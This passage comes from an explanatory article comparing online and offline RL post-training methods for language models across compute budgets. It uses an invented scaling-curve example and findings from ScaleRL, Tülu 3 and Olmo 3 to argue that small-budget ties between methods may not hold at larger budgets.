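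In an invented example with $B = 1$, both methods start at a score of 30%. The fast method has a ceiling of 52% and makes half its gain in 500 GPU-hours. The slow method has a ceiling of 61% and takes 2,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain.

| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 41.0 | 36.2 |
| 2,000 | 47.6 | 45.5 |
| 3,167 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 20,000 | 51.5 | 58.2 |

Which method looked better would depend on when the study stopped. The fast method is ahead at 2,000 GPU-hours, the two are tied at about 3,200, and the slow method leads by almost 7 points at 20,000.

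Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to produce such curves and found that some methods that looked better at a small budget did worse at a large one. The choice of loss and the batch size could change the ceiling, while advantage normalization and the order of the training problems mostly changed how quickly a run approached it. Computing the model's final layer at higher precision had one of the largest effects, raising the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Researchers who overlooked this could mistake a rounding problem for a weakness in the algorithm.

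The researchers ran their own recipe, ScaleRL, for 100,000 GPU-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest of the run. But the curves measure success on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, and the study included only online methods, not offline DPO or one-pass filtering.

Short runs may also fail to reveal a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that a curve that levels off and a straight line in the logarithm of compute both fit its results well over the observed range. It also finds that GPU-hours per step rise as answers get longer, so equal numbers of steps don't mean equal compute. Plotting those runs against steps or GPU-hours led to similar conclusions, but the two measures could lead to different conclusions in a comparison with an offline method, whose answers stay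 the same length.

### Whether ties last as budgets grow

Offline training has fewer ways to use more compute. It can make more passes over the same pairs, but in Tülu 3, length-normalized DPO got worse when training went from one pass to three. Tülu 3 also combined UltraFeedback's existing answers into more pairs, which increased the dataset from 64,000 pairs to 383,000. The average score hardly changed, and scores on GSM8K and AlpacaEval fell slightly. Adding new prompts did help, but someone has to pay for the new answers and judgments they require.

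An online run can use extra compute to sample new answers from the policy as it improves. GRPO overtook RAFT++ only after about 100 iterations, and the longest RL run for Olmo 3 was still improving when Ai2 ran out of compute. These cases suggest some ties at small budgets would become online wins at larger ones. They don't prove this for comparisons with offline DPO, because RAFT++ is itself online and Ai2 didn't give DPO a comparable budget.

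If offline DPO and PPO reach similar scores on a small compute budget and DPO uses a fourteenth of the GPU-hours, a team with a similar budget should probably use DPO. This result doesn't show that the two methods would still tie at a laboratory with a thousand times as much compute.

None of these studies compares offline DPO, one-pass filtering and a well-tuned online method from the same starting model across a wide range of compute budgets. Such a test would need separate runs at perhaps five budgets, from about 10 to 10,000 GPU-hours, counting the compute for generation, scoring and tuning. The offline runs should be able to use larger budgets for more prompts and more answers from the starting model, because repeating the same pairs would understate how well offline training can do.
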